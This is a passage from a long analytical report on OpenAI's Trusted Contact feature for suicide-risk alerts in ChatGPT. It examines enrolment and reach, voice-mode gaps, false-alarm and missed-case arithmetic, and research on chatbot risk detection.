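It also applies less to users who already see a therapist. They could choose a contact during a session and add that person to their safety plan, although OpenAI's guidance does not suggest this. Users with no therapist have only the help page to guide them, and their contact may be the only person who ever learns of the danger.

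Choosing the right contact matters even more because ChatGPT accepts only one. The teenagers in the second YST trial had three or four adults each, so if one was away or unsympathetic, they could turn to another. If a ChatGPT user has just quarrelled with their contact, OpenAI has no one else to alert.

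## Whether opt-in alerts reach people in crisis

OpenAI can send an alert only about someone who already has an active contact, which rules out many people. In this section, reach means the share of people in crisis for whom an alert is possible, regardless of whether the software detects the danger or what the contact does next.

Trusted Contact can cover a person in crisis only if they know the feature exists, have named a contact who accepted, are using the account linked to that contact, and are typing rather than speaking. OpenAI has released figures only on typing versus speaking, and those are rough. The other evidence is a small test by journalists, two vague statements from the company, and specialists' views on why people might not sign up.

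### NPR's search for the feature

In September 2026, NPR set out to learn how ChatGPT tells users about Trusted Contact and whether they hear of it early enough to sign up before any crisis, much as patients name an emergency contact at a doctor's office.

Chatterjee, who uses ChatGPT, had never received a notice about Trusted Contact. Neither had her editor or several other users they asked. Her colleague Megan Lim, a radio producer who had never used the chatbot, then opened the app and created an account. The app prompted her to choose a voice but did not mention the feature. When she asked about it directly, ChatGPT answered that it could not see such a feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee told it that she meant OpenAI's own product. It then explained, correctly, that it can notify someone only if the user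 has set up a contact in advance.

This very small test shows that OpenAI does not tell every user about the feature, but not what share of users it has told. Lim also seems to have asked her question aloud, since ChatGPT had greeted her in a British accent. Trusted Contact did not work with voice at the time, so the wrong answer may have been limited to voice mode. On its help page, OpenAI invites users to ask ChatGPT about the status of their contact or how to manage one, and a typed question might have gotten a better answer.

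Even so, a wrong answer about where to find Trusted Contact could do harm. Someone who has heard about the feature from a friend or therapist may well ask ChatGPT, and may give up if told that it belongs to a different app.

### "May" and "good adoption"

On how people learn about the feature, OpenAI spokesperson Raila told NPR that when ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress in what someone is typing, it "may" tell them to set up Trusted Contact. NPR's test could not check this because Lim gave no sign of distress. OpenAI has not said how often ChatGPT makes the suggestion or what leads it to do so.

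Suggesting the feature to distressed users targets the people who most need a contact, but it may come too late for their current crisis. The contact has up to a week to accept, and OpenAI cannot send an alert until they do. If most suicidal crises are brief, as Whiteside's coalition argues, a contact invited during one may become active only after it has passed, and the alerts would then protect the user only in a later crisis. The invitation is unlikely to bring help sooner, because it describes the role and gives the friend no reason to think that anything is urgent.

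The second reply was that OpenAI had seen "good adoption". Readers can learn very little from this without numbers, because ChatGPT has so many users. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI could fairly call it good adoption if six million of them had a contact, even though that would be only one user in 200.

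Even an exact count of enrolled users would not show whether the alerts reach people in crisis, since those people may not be the ones who enrol. Cautious users with plenty of friends might sign up in large numbers while isolated users do not. It would be more useful to know how many users who show signs of suicidal planning have an active contact. OpenAI has already estimated how many users show such signs each week, so it could presumably count how many of them are enrolled.

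### Reluctance to name anyone

Lockman expects the feature to have the most trouble with people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that they may be more reluctant than others to respond to a chatbot's nudge to sign up. She said people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden. That belief gives them a reason not to ask a friend for anything.

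Naming a contact can also suggest to that person that the user is at risk, because the invitation explains what the role is for. A user who has kept suicidal thoughts secret may expect the friend to ask why they need a contact, and may not be willing to answer.

Many people who think about suicide tell nobody, and they may be especially common among those who confide in a chatbot. Speaking about chatbots in general, Wright of the APA told NPR that people in the United States feel unable to turn to each other because they feel like a burden, and that a free, nonjudgmental tool available at any hour has a clear appeal. If she is right, some of the people most drawn to ChatGPT are also the hardest to enrol. No one knows how many users in crisis have already confided in another person, so it is unclear how common Lockman's problem is.

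Her argument is a prediction, since she had no enrolment data either. It fits what researchers know about burdensomeness, but a chatbot's suggestion might work better than she expects for some people. Typing a friend's email address is easier than starting a conversation about suicide, and the invitation partly explains the request. A user could also present it to the friend as a precaution, like exchanging spare keys.

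Wilcox's concern that a refused invitation could add to a user's distress applies to people who have overcome this reluctance. OpenAI notes on its help page that an invitation can fail for several reasons and that a conversation beforehand can help. But an invitation that went to a spam folder could still feel like a rejection to someone who already believes they are a burden.

Nobody has reported how often this happens. OpenAI should be able to find out, because it says it may process information on whether invited people accepted, declined or let the invitation expire. It could publish the totals without identifying anybody.

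### People who wanted such an option

Whiteside offers contrary evidence from focus groups that she and her colleagues held in 2026 with members of their peer support groups. They asked participants how they used chatbots and how the technology could help them more. According to Whiteside, participants wanted a trusted contact option that they could set up in advance, "while they were thinking clearly".

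This is the only reported evidence of what people with experience of suicidal crises think of the idea, and it suggests that some of them would want a contact. Its main limit is that the participants belong to a peer support group, so they have already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. Many of them now occasionally turn to chatbots in addition to human support. They are quite different from the people Lockman worries about, who have never told anyone. Whiteside thinks the feature could help people like her group members in particular.

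NPR does not give the number of participants or say whether the groups met before or after the launch in May. People may also want an option but never set it up. Whiteside said the participants wanted somebody whom "they could reach out to" when under a lot of stress or overwhelmed by suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact encourages users to do this, but it can also send a message on their behalf. The reported comments do not show whether the participants wanted that too.

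Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, which suggests that set-up is a minor obstacle, at least for someone who is calm. But she is an expert who knew what she was looking for, so her trial does not show whether an ordinary user would find the setting without being told about it, which is where NPR found a problem when it tested the feature.

Lockman and Whiteside both expect people who are already used to opening up to benefit more easily, so they disagree less than it first appears. The crucial question is how many of the people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT are used to opening up.

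### Asking everyone before a crisis

Wilcox's proposal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency would address both the lack of awareness and the poor timing. A user who is well can think about whom to choose, and the contact has time to accept. If everyone is asked to name a contact, a person who has told no one about their suicidal thoughts could name a friend without revealing them, and truthfully say that the app had asked.

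Experience in other fields supports the idea that how an organization presents a choice affects how many people take it up. For example, far more employees join pension schemes when employers enroll them automatically and let them opt out than when they have to sign up themselves. People put off forms, forget them or never learn they exist, even when they like what is on offer.

OpenAI could not copy automatic enrolment, however, because it does not know whom a user trusts and the contact has to agree. The closest it could come is to ask every user to name a contact and let them skip the question. The app already asks new users to choose a voice, so adding an optional question at that stage seems feasible. Existing users could see it the next time they log in.

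The likely gain is hard to estimate. Naming a trusted contact involves asking a friend for a favour, unlike joining a pension scheme, and many people who feel well would probably skip the question because they see no need for it. OpenAI might also worry that a question about suicide would put off people who came for help with an unrelated task, such as a spreadsheet. It could word the question more generally, but users would still need to understand that the company may contact someone about their conversations. These are not strong reasons against trying, and OpenAI could test the question on a small share of new accounts before deciding.

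### Second accounts

OpenAI attaches the contact to one account, so enrolment does not follow the person. That is what makes Wilcox's objection about second accounts possible.

A person can have several ChatGPT accounts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that it can count the same person more than once because of multiple accounts, devices and cookies. But this does not show how many people have a second account, let alone how many would use one to avoid an alert.

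Some users would probably bypass the alerts without meaning to. A user might have named a contact on a personal account but spend the working day logged in to an employer's workspace, where the feature is not available. If that person mentions suicide in the work account, their contact will not get an alert.

Deliberate avoidance of the alerts is harder to prevent. A user can open a second account, remove the contact in the settings, or switch to another company's chatbot. OpenAI could block second accounts only by linking accounts that seem to belong to the same person, which would mean monitoring users more closely than they agreed to. Avoidance matters less than people never enrolling, since it affects only those who sign up and later change their minds.

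### Spoken conversations

NPR paraphrased Raila as saying that Trusted Contact was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode, so her exact meaning is uncertain. She probably meant that spoken conversations do not lead to alerts, since users set up a contact in the settings menu.

It is unclear whether Trusted Contact still excluded voice conversations in December 2026, but it probably did, because OpenAI's release notes for most of the autumn list no change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page last updated in November, describes voice conversations in detail without mentioning Trusted Contact. That proves little, because the August help page on Trusted Contact did not mention voice either, although the exclusion was in force a few weeks later.

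Neither page warns that talking to ChatGPT aloud may leave an enrolled user without an alert, so a user who reads both could reasonably believe that spoken conversations are covered.

OpenAI has not explained the exclusion, but a lack of monitoring does not seem to be the reason. In July 2026, the company introduced new voice models called GPT-Live. According to its safety-testing report, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it uses the same monitoring and review infrastructure for them as for its text models. Its systems check what the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect potentially unsafe content, they can change or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the conversation.

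OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that it may alert the parent linked to a teenager's account if the teenager's voice conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm or suicide. For adults, the company mentions only that it has adapted its support for conversations about self-harm, including helplines, to voice.

Before sending an alert, ChatGPT has to tell adult users that it may notify their contact. This may be difficult when someone is talking with the phone in a pocket, because they would not see a message on the screen. A spoken notice could solve this, and the system can already play spoken safety messages. There may be other obstacles that OpenAI has not made public.

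The exclusion could affect many people. In July, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT using features such as Voice and Dictation. By November, according to ClawBeat, the figure was 250 million, or about 21% of the 1.2 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that voice use had nearly doubled since July, but OpenAI gave no audience totals or method.

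The 21% overstates the share of users whom the exclusion affects. It includes people who use Dictation, which turns speech into text that the user can edit and send like a typed message, so alerts presumably cover it. It also includes everyone who spoke to ChatGPT at least once in the week, and many of them will have typed as well. The figure describes all users, and people in crisis may behave differently. Some may find it easier to speak than to type when they are upset, while others may not want to be overheard.

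A single chat can also mix speech and typing, because ChatGPT adds a transcript after a voice conversation and the user can then continue by typing. OpenAI does not say whether the software that looks for signs of suicide risk takes the spoken part into account once the user starts typing. If it does, a few typed words could be enough for the software to check the whole conversation. Otherwise, someone could talk about suicide for an hour and then type a harmless question without being flagged.

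Very little is known about who relies on speech. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's community forum about the retirement of an older voice mode, one user writes that speaking suits the way their brain works and is faster than typing and safer while driving. People who are blind, have limited use of their hands or struggle with reading and writing presumably depend on it more. Some of them cannot realistically type instead, so the exclusion removes most of the feature's value for them.

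### A worked example

The example below shows how quickly reach can shrink when several conditions must all be met. It multiplies NPR's estimate of 1.35 million people a week by three percentages, which are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week | NPR's estimate | 1,350,000 |
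| Have invited a contact | 2% | 27,000 |
| The contact has accepted | 80% | 21,600 |
| Type instead of speaking | 90% | 19,440 |

On these assumptions, an alert would be possible for 19,440 people, or 1.44% of the total. No alert would be possible for the other 1,330,560, even if the software and the reviewers never made a mistake.

Enrolment matters far more than the other two steps because it starts so low. Extending the feature to voice would reach 2,160 more people, while raising enrolment from 2% to 4% would reach 19,440 more. At 20% enrolment, an alert would be possible for 194,400 people, still only about one in seven. These estimates favour Wilcox's proposal to offer the feature to everyone over any of the smaller repairs, although voice coverage matters a great deal to the people who depend on it.

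The real figures could be quite different. Enrolment could be higher among people in crisis than among users in general if ChatGPT often suggests the feature to distressed users and they follow the advice, or lower if Lockman is right about reluctance. The example also treats the steps as independent, but someone with few close friends may be less likely both to invite a contact and to have the invitation accepted. It leaves out second accounts and work accounts, which would reduce the total further.

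The starting number is also uncertain. If the same 0.15% applied to 1.2 billion users, it would be 1.8 million people, of whom 25,920 would be within reach, the same percentage as before. The feature could still be worthwhile at that low percentage, because even the lower estimate of 19,440 people a week is large, and helping a small fraction of them would matter.

### Whether it could have reached Sophie Rottenberg

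Sophie Rottenberg, the woman in NPR's August report, died in February 2025, 15 months before Trusted Contact launched, so any effect it might have had in her case is hypothetical. (NPR's September report gives the year of her death as 2024.)

In several ways, she would have been easy to reach. She was an adult who used ChatGPT regularly and told it explicitly that she was having suicidal thoughts. She could have named her parents, who were looking after her, or her best friend, to whom she was very close, as a trusted contact. None of them knew how serious her condition was, so an alert would have told them something new.

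But her account would have needed a trusted contact first. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help, call 988, and make a safety plan that included writing down the phone numbers of trusted friends and relatives. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that her daughter was unable to act on much of this advice, probably because long bulleted lists were easy to ignore. She might not have acted on a suggestion to set up Trusted Contact either.

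Reiley also described how ashamed her daughter was of struggling after a successful career, and Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, noticed the same shame. Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have explored why the daughter didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and helped her find a way to do it. She is the kind of user Lockman has in mind, and inviting a parent or friend to be a contact could have felt like admitting what she was trying to hide.

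An earlier offer would have had a better chance of working. Her conversations show that she used ChatGPT mostly as a personal assistant, for things like recipes and job applications. If the app had asked every user to name a contact, she could have chosen her best friend as a matter of routine, without revealing anything. It is impossible to know whether she would have done so, or whether she would have kept the contact as her condition worsened.

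Reiley believes that without the chatbot to turn to, her daughter would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. Chatterjee reported on air that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. A single case cannot show whether her daughter would have confided more in others, but the possibility raises a difficulty for a feature that relies on users to involve other people. Someone who finds it easier to confide in ChatGPT than in a friend may see little reason to involve the friend.

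## False alarms and missed cases

Even when a user has an active contact and types every message, OpenAI has to judge from text alone whether the user is in serious danger. Desai doubts that algorithms can handle the nuances of that judgment.

OpenAI can get the judgment wrong in two ways. It can send an alert about someone who was not at serious risk (a false alarm), or send no alert about an enrolled user who was (a missed case). Statisticians measure such errors in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flags, or of alerts, that are correct.

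Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its help page gives any of these figures for Trusted Contact, but a hypothetical example can show what kind of errors to expect.

### Why most flags could be wrong

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the same rate applied to enrolled users, a million of them active in a week would include 1,500 such people. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 1,350 of the 1,500, but it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

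The software is poor at identifying users at risk because they are so rare. For every user at risk there are about 666 who are not, so wrongly flagging even 1% of those users produces nearly seven false alarms for each one who is at risk. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, comparing the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It wrote that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives".

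Reviewers then remove many of the wrong flags. If they confirm 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, OpenAI sends 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 false alarms, so about 55% of alerts are correct. The software missed 150 people and the reviewers dismissed another 135, so OpenAI sends no alert for 285 people at risk (19%).

Before any reviewer has looked at a flag, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, so a wrong flag has a downside even if the reviewers catch it. In the example, 9,985 people who are not at risk see that notice, ten times as many as the 999 whose contact hears from OpenAI. If the false alarms affected different people each week, about 5% of enrolled users would have one within a year. They would more likely affect the same people repeatedly, such as those who often write about suicide for their work.

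Enrolled users may also be at higher or lower risk than average. If people who have been suicidal before are more likely to sign up, the share at risk in a given week might be 1%, and about 89% of alerts would be correct. If the feature mostly attracts cautious people who have little need for it, the share might be half of OpenAI's estimate, and only 38% of alerts would be correct. The system would miss 19% of cases either way, because that rate depends only on how well the software and the reviewers recognize people at risk.

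The nearest real figures come from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. For *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how software had rated them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. A language model that searched for the same content had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only six of its 11 flags (54.5%) were correct. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

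Ash's flags were correct more often than the 12% in the example mainly because risk was more common, at 1% of conversations. In a group where 0.15% of people were at risk, a system with perfect sensitivity and the same specificity as Ash would be correct in only about 15% of its flags.

### Moving the threshold

Such software usually gives each conversation a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger a flag. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people at risk. The table compares three invented settings, each applied to the same million users with the same reviewers.

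| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags to review | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 99.9% | 2,049 | 945 | 100 | 90% | 555 (37%) |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 11,335 | 1,215 | 999 | 55% | 285 (19%) |
| Loose | 97% | 97% | 31,410 | 1,310 | 2,996 | 30% | 190 (13%) |

Each step to a looser setting adds more false alarms per additional person reached. Going from the strict to the middle setting reaches 270 more people, with about three extra false alarms for each. Going from the middle to the loose setting reaches only about 95 more, with 21 extra false alarms for each. The loose setting also gives reviewers nearly three times as much to read, so OpenAI would have to hire more reviewers, let them spend less time on each conversation, or give up its aim of finishing within an hour.

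The best alert threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case, so arithmetic alone is not enough to choose it. OpenAI has not published its threshold for alerts. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because its software underestimated the severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking. It did not say how many more false positives it would accept as a result.

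### Talk, intent and later attempts

Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on what OpenAI is trying to detect. Someone may talk about suicide with no wish to act, may seriously intend to act at the time of typing, or may attempt suicide weeks later. The example counts an alert as correct if the user showed explicit signs of planning or intent, regardless of what happened afterwards.

People can usually agree on whether somebody has talked about suicide. In the Ash study, clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Serious intent is harder to judge, partly because it changes quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation.

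Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) and found that prediction of suicide attempts was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in 50 years. They recommended machine learning because few of the studies had combined several risk factors.

Machine learning has not yet solved the problem. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 prediction models, covering more than 14 million people, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most looked accurate overall, but in most, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high-risk later died by suicide. *Suicide prediction models* (2020) also concluded that existing tools were inadequate but left open the possibility of better ones.

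In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm (sensitivity), and correctly left 91% to 95% of everyone else unflagged (specificity). Only 6% to 17% of the people classed as high-risk went on to have either outcome. The researchers also calculated that 0.1% of a typical algorithm's warnings would be right if it predicted suicide over a year in the general population, compared with 66% if it predicted repeat self-harm among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves.

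Spittal and colleagues concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat. Their evidence comes from health records and registries, and most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. A chat may show what a person is thinking at the time, which no health record does, so software that reads chats could be more accurate, but none of these reviews tests that.

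Suicide is even harder to predict over the short periods that matter most for an alert. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) modelled predictions for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. They estimated about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a single day. The ratio rises as the period shortens because fewer patients die by suicide in that time.

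This evidence counts heavily against Trusted Contact only if an alert is treated as a forecast. Teismann and colleagues describe an alternative in which clinicians assess how severe a person's suicidal thoughts, intent and plans are now, and act as a precaution if serious harm is plausible. Doctors treat chest pain in much the same way, without first working out the odds of a heart attack. OpenAI's test of a "serious safety concern" fits this approach fairly well. Under it, an alert about someone who was planning suicide on Tuesday would be correct even if they felt better on Wednesday. However, precaution is a good reason to act only if the action itself does little harm, so the case for alerts still depends on how much harm false ones do.

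The research also suggests that the 19% missed in the example understates the share missed among all enrolled users in danger, because it counts only those who typed explicit signs. Lowering the threshold would not detect users who wrote nothing about their suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues cite estimates that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them to others. Between 11% and 17% of people asked about a suicide attempt said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

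### How well chatbots recognize danger

Most published tests measure how a chatbot replies, not whether separate monitoring software raises a flag. In the Ash study of 20,000 conversations, the monitoring software missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The software caught 456 of the conversations that a second language model had picked out. Even if all 456 were genuine, the software found at most about 85% of the cases.

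Ash counted a conversation as handled if the reply was good, even if the conversation wasn't flagged. Trusted Contact alerts also require a flag, so good scores for ChatGPT's replies are weak evidence about how well its alerts work.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues used language models to play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They said the chatbot missed possible risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. But in 53.3%, they said it failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

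That second failure could matter for alerts, because if ChatGPT notices an ambiguous remark but does not ask what the user meant, a reviewer has to guess. The test has some weaknesses. All ten of its authors are affiliated with the mental health company Spring Health, and the clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic.

Language models did much worse in a test with real conversations. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* compared models' ratings with human ratings of 100 transcripts from a German crisis helpline for young people. The models recognized only 38% to 44% of the high-risk cases, depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. With two of the three sets of instructions, the models also wrongly rated about a fifth of the other cases as high-risk. The transcripts date from 2021 and 2022, and newer models may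 do better. But these young people had contacted a crisis service, so their distress should have been easier to see than distress in a passing remark to ChatGPT.

### Hints, long chats and innocent explanations

Models respond less reliably to indirect statements. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a test by Tong Li and colleagues in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. They also cite simulations by Wei and colleagues in which the signs of risk made sense only to someone who knew the user's culture. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of its replies. GPT-5 did much better, at 41.7%, but still left the risk unmentioned in most replies. NDTV's question about whether OpenAI's reviewers will understand Indian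 culture also applies to the software, which screens conversations before the reviewers see them.

Some users express themselves in ways no general system could decode. One Ash user made up a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and colours showed how urgent they were. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, Ash's monitoring software did not react.

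Peart and colleagues tested whether it matters that people often reveal distress bit by bit. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages. The user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep or seeing less of other people. The signs came either all in the last message or one at a time throughout. The support workers decided what reply they would expect in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

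GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs of distress appeared together and in 3% when they were spread out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, so models do not have to be this sensitive to how people reveal their distress. The workers' expectations were nearly the same for both versions.

The 3% is not an estimate of how many cases Trusted Contact catches, because none of the signs mentioned a plan to end one's life and the researchers used the models without the extra instructions, safety software and memory that ChatGPT adds. An alert may also be the wrong response to such signs. Peart and colleagues cite an expert group that recommended immediate help for threats of suicide and talk of death, but contacting a mental health professional for changes such as hopelessness, withdrawal and poor sleep. Under those recommendations, OpenAI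 is right to wait for talk of suicide. However, a user whose condition worsens over weeks without mentioning suicide may never trigger a flag.

Peart and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kalinich and colleagues, in which models recognized suicidal statements less reliably the later they came in real therapy transcripts. Clinicians who did the same task were as accurate after 200 turns as at the start, although eight of the nine commercial models still outperformed them at that point. The models' decline is worrying because some people talk to ChatGPT for hours.

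*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) recreated real cases of harm in stages and found that 54.8% of the chatbots' harmful replies came in the first two, when people hinted at their distress. If flagging software also misses these hints, alerts will tend to come late in a crisis, when the contact has less time to help.

Software can raise a false alarm by ignoring an innocent explanation or miss a real case by accepting a false one. A novelist may write a convincing scene about a suicidal character, and software that reacts only to the words will flag it. Someone in danger may also claim to be writing a novel. Stamatis and colleagues tested part of this problem by adding an innocent reason to questions about suicide and self-harm. The share of harmful answers rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 29%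 to 23% for GPT-5.2.

### OpenAI's own results

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 model replied as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

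A week after Trusted Contact launched, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a way to recognize danger that emerges gradually. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a specially trained model may write a "safety summary", a short factual note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question on Thursday, ChatGPT may then connect the two.

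In OpenAI's tests, its updates improved safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who is well as a possible suicide risk.

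OpenAI does not say whether the software behind Trusted Contact uses the summaries. If it does, it should miss fewer people who reveal their distress over several days. But Peart and colleagues warn that a model that gives more weight to scattered signs may treat a single late night as a warning sign. They recommend that developers also test models on conversations that give no cause for concern. OpenAI checked that the summaries left the quality of everyday chats broadly unchanged, but it gave no figure for conversations flagged by mistake.

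### Other alert systems

Some American schools use software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm and alerts staff. Like Trusted Contact, it has to find a few people in danger by searching a mass of ordinary writing. Its error rates would not apply directly to Trusted Contact, because schools can monitor pupils who never asked for it and pupils have to write essays about tragedies.

OpenAI's alerts to parents are a closer match, since they also combine software with human review. Their trigger is broader, so they should flag some teenagers whom a test limited to suicide would miss, and they probably alarm more parents unnecessarily. OpenAI had been running these alerts for seven months when it launched Trusted Contact, but it reported no results in the launch announcement, such as how many flags the reviewers rejected or how many parents thought an alert was mistaken.

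OpenAI could collect such figures for Trusted Contact by asking users and contacts afterwards whether the alert was justified, although some users would deny a real crisis. The sample alert does not include this question. Missed cases are harder to count because someone has to read conversations that the software did not flag. The Ash researchers found six cases in a sample of 600. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, finding 100 cases would mean reading the conversations of about 67,000 users.

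### What human review adds

OpenAI responds to worries about mistakes by saying that "every notification undergoes trained human review before it is sent". It adds that no system is perfect and that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

OpenAI's human review reduces false alarms but not missed cases. In the example, it raises the share of correct warnings from 12% to 55%, and a reviewer who reads the whole conversation should be able to tell a novelist's notes from a plea for help. But review does nothing for people the software overlooked, and it adds missed cases whenever a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag.

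The reviewers' accuracy depends on what they have to judge. Ash's clinicians nearly always agreed on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had the harder task of rating how much danger a simulated user was in. They chose the level the designers had intended in 72% of ratings, and nearly all their other ratings were lower. The simulated users may not have conveyed their danger clearly, but this may also be true of real users.

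Clinicians struggle to predict suicide attempts even when they have met the patient. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, their assessments scored 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A British inquiry that Peart and colleagues cite covered 1,538 people who had died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

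OpenAI's reviewers have an easier task because they do not have to predict a suicide attempt, but they know less about the user than a clinician would. Saltz and Leibowicz call earlier self-harm and suicide attempts the most reliable signs of future risk and note that most AI systems have no access to that history. A reviewer reading a chat would not have it either unless the user had mentioned it.

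### What each error costs

A false alarm frightens the contact, who may spend the night trying to reach a friend who is asleep. The user then learns that a company has told someone that they discussed suicide. Some users would laugh it off, but others might feel humiliated or quarrel with the contact. If a user removes the contact in annoyance, nobody will be alerted in a later crisis. A panicked contact might also call the emergency services, which makes the false alarm more serious.

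Repeated false alarms could do more lasting damage. After two false alarms, a contact may wait until morning to respond to a third alert, just as hospital staff can grow used to monitors that go off too often. None of the seven specialists reports evidence on how often this happens with Trusted Contact. The risk is greatest for users who regularly write about suicide for reasons other than feeling suicidal, because the same contact receives every alert about them.

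Some false alarms may do good, since a user who is lonely and miserable but in no danger might welcome a call from a friend. The harm is much more serious when clinicians wrongly class a patient as high-risk. Teismann and colleagues describe delayed trauma treatment and restrictions on the patient's freedom, neither of which an alert causes by itself.

Missed cases can end in death, which seems to favour a low threshold, but only if alerts help. Trials of named supporters and caring messages give limited grounds for confidence that they do. The loose setting produces 21 extra false alarms for each additional person reached, which is easy to justify if alerts often interrupt a crisis but seems too many if they help only a little.

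A missed case can also mislead the contact, who may take silence as a sign that all is well. Teismann and colleagues warn of a similar problem in clinics, where staff typically do little to prevent suicide in patients they have classed as low-risk. The absence of an alert is even weaker evidence of safety than a low-risk rating, because the user may have spoken instead of typing, used another account or stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI's advice to users not to rely on the feature alone is just as important for contacts.

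A correct alert can also end in false reassurance. The message includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. This is honest and may make a false alarm less distressing, but it also gives the contact a reason to dismiss a real one. The contact has no transcript to check and can only ask the person. Most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel writes in *Chatbot Safety*.

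Suppose that, in the middle setting, half of the people at risk and everyone who is not at risk tell their contact that they are fine. About 600 of the roughly 1,600 users who say so would be in danger. Hearing "I'm fine" would lower the chance that the alert was right only from 55% to 38%.

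## What happens after the alert, and the case for trained counsellors

OpenAI's help pages don't describe any further step the company takes after sending an alert. The contact, who knows only that suicide came up in a worrying way, has to decide what to do. They may be asleep, at work or in another country, and have probably never been trained for this. Wilcox would rather have a trained 988 counsellor join the chat.

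### What the contact can do

The guide that OpenAI links to in the alert is more practical than the alert. It suggests ways to start the conversation, such as asking whether now is a good time to talk. If the user admits to suicidal thoughts, the contact can ask whether they might act on them today or soon, and what would help them feel safe. The contact can then offer to call or text a crisis line together with the user. If the user does not want to talk and seems safe for now, the guide advises the contact to respect that and offer to bring in someone else.

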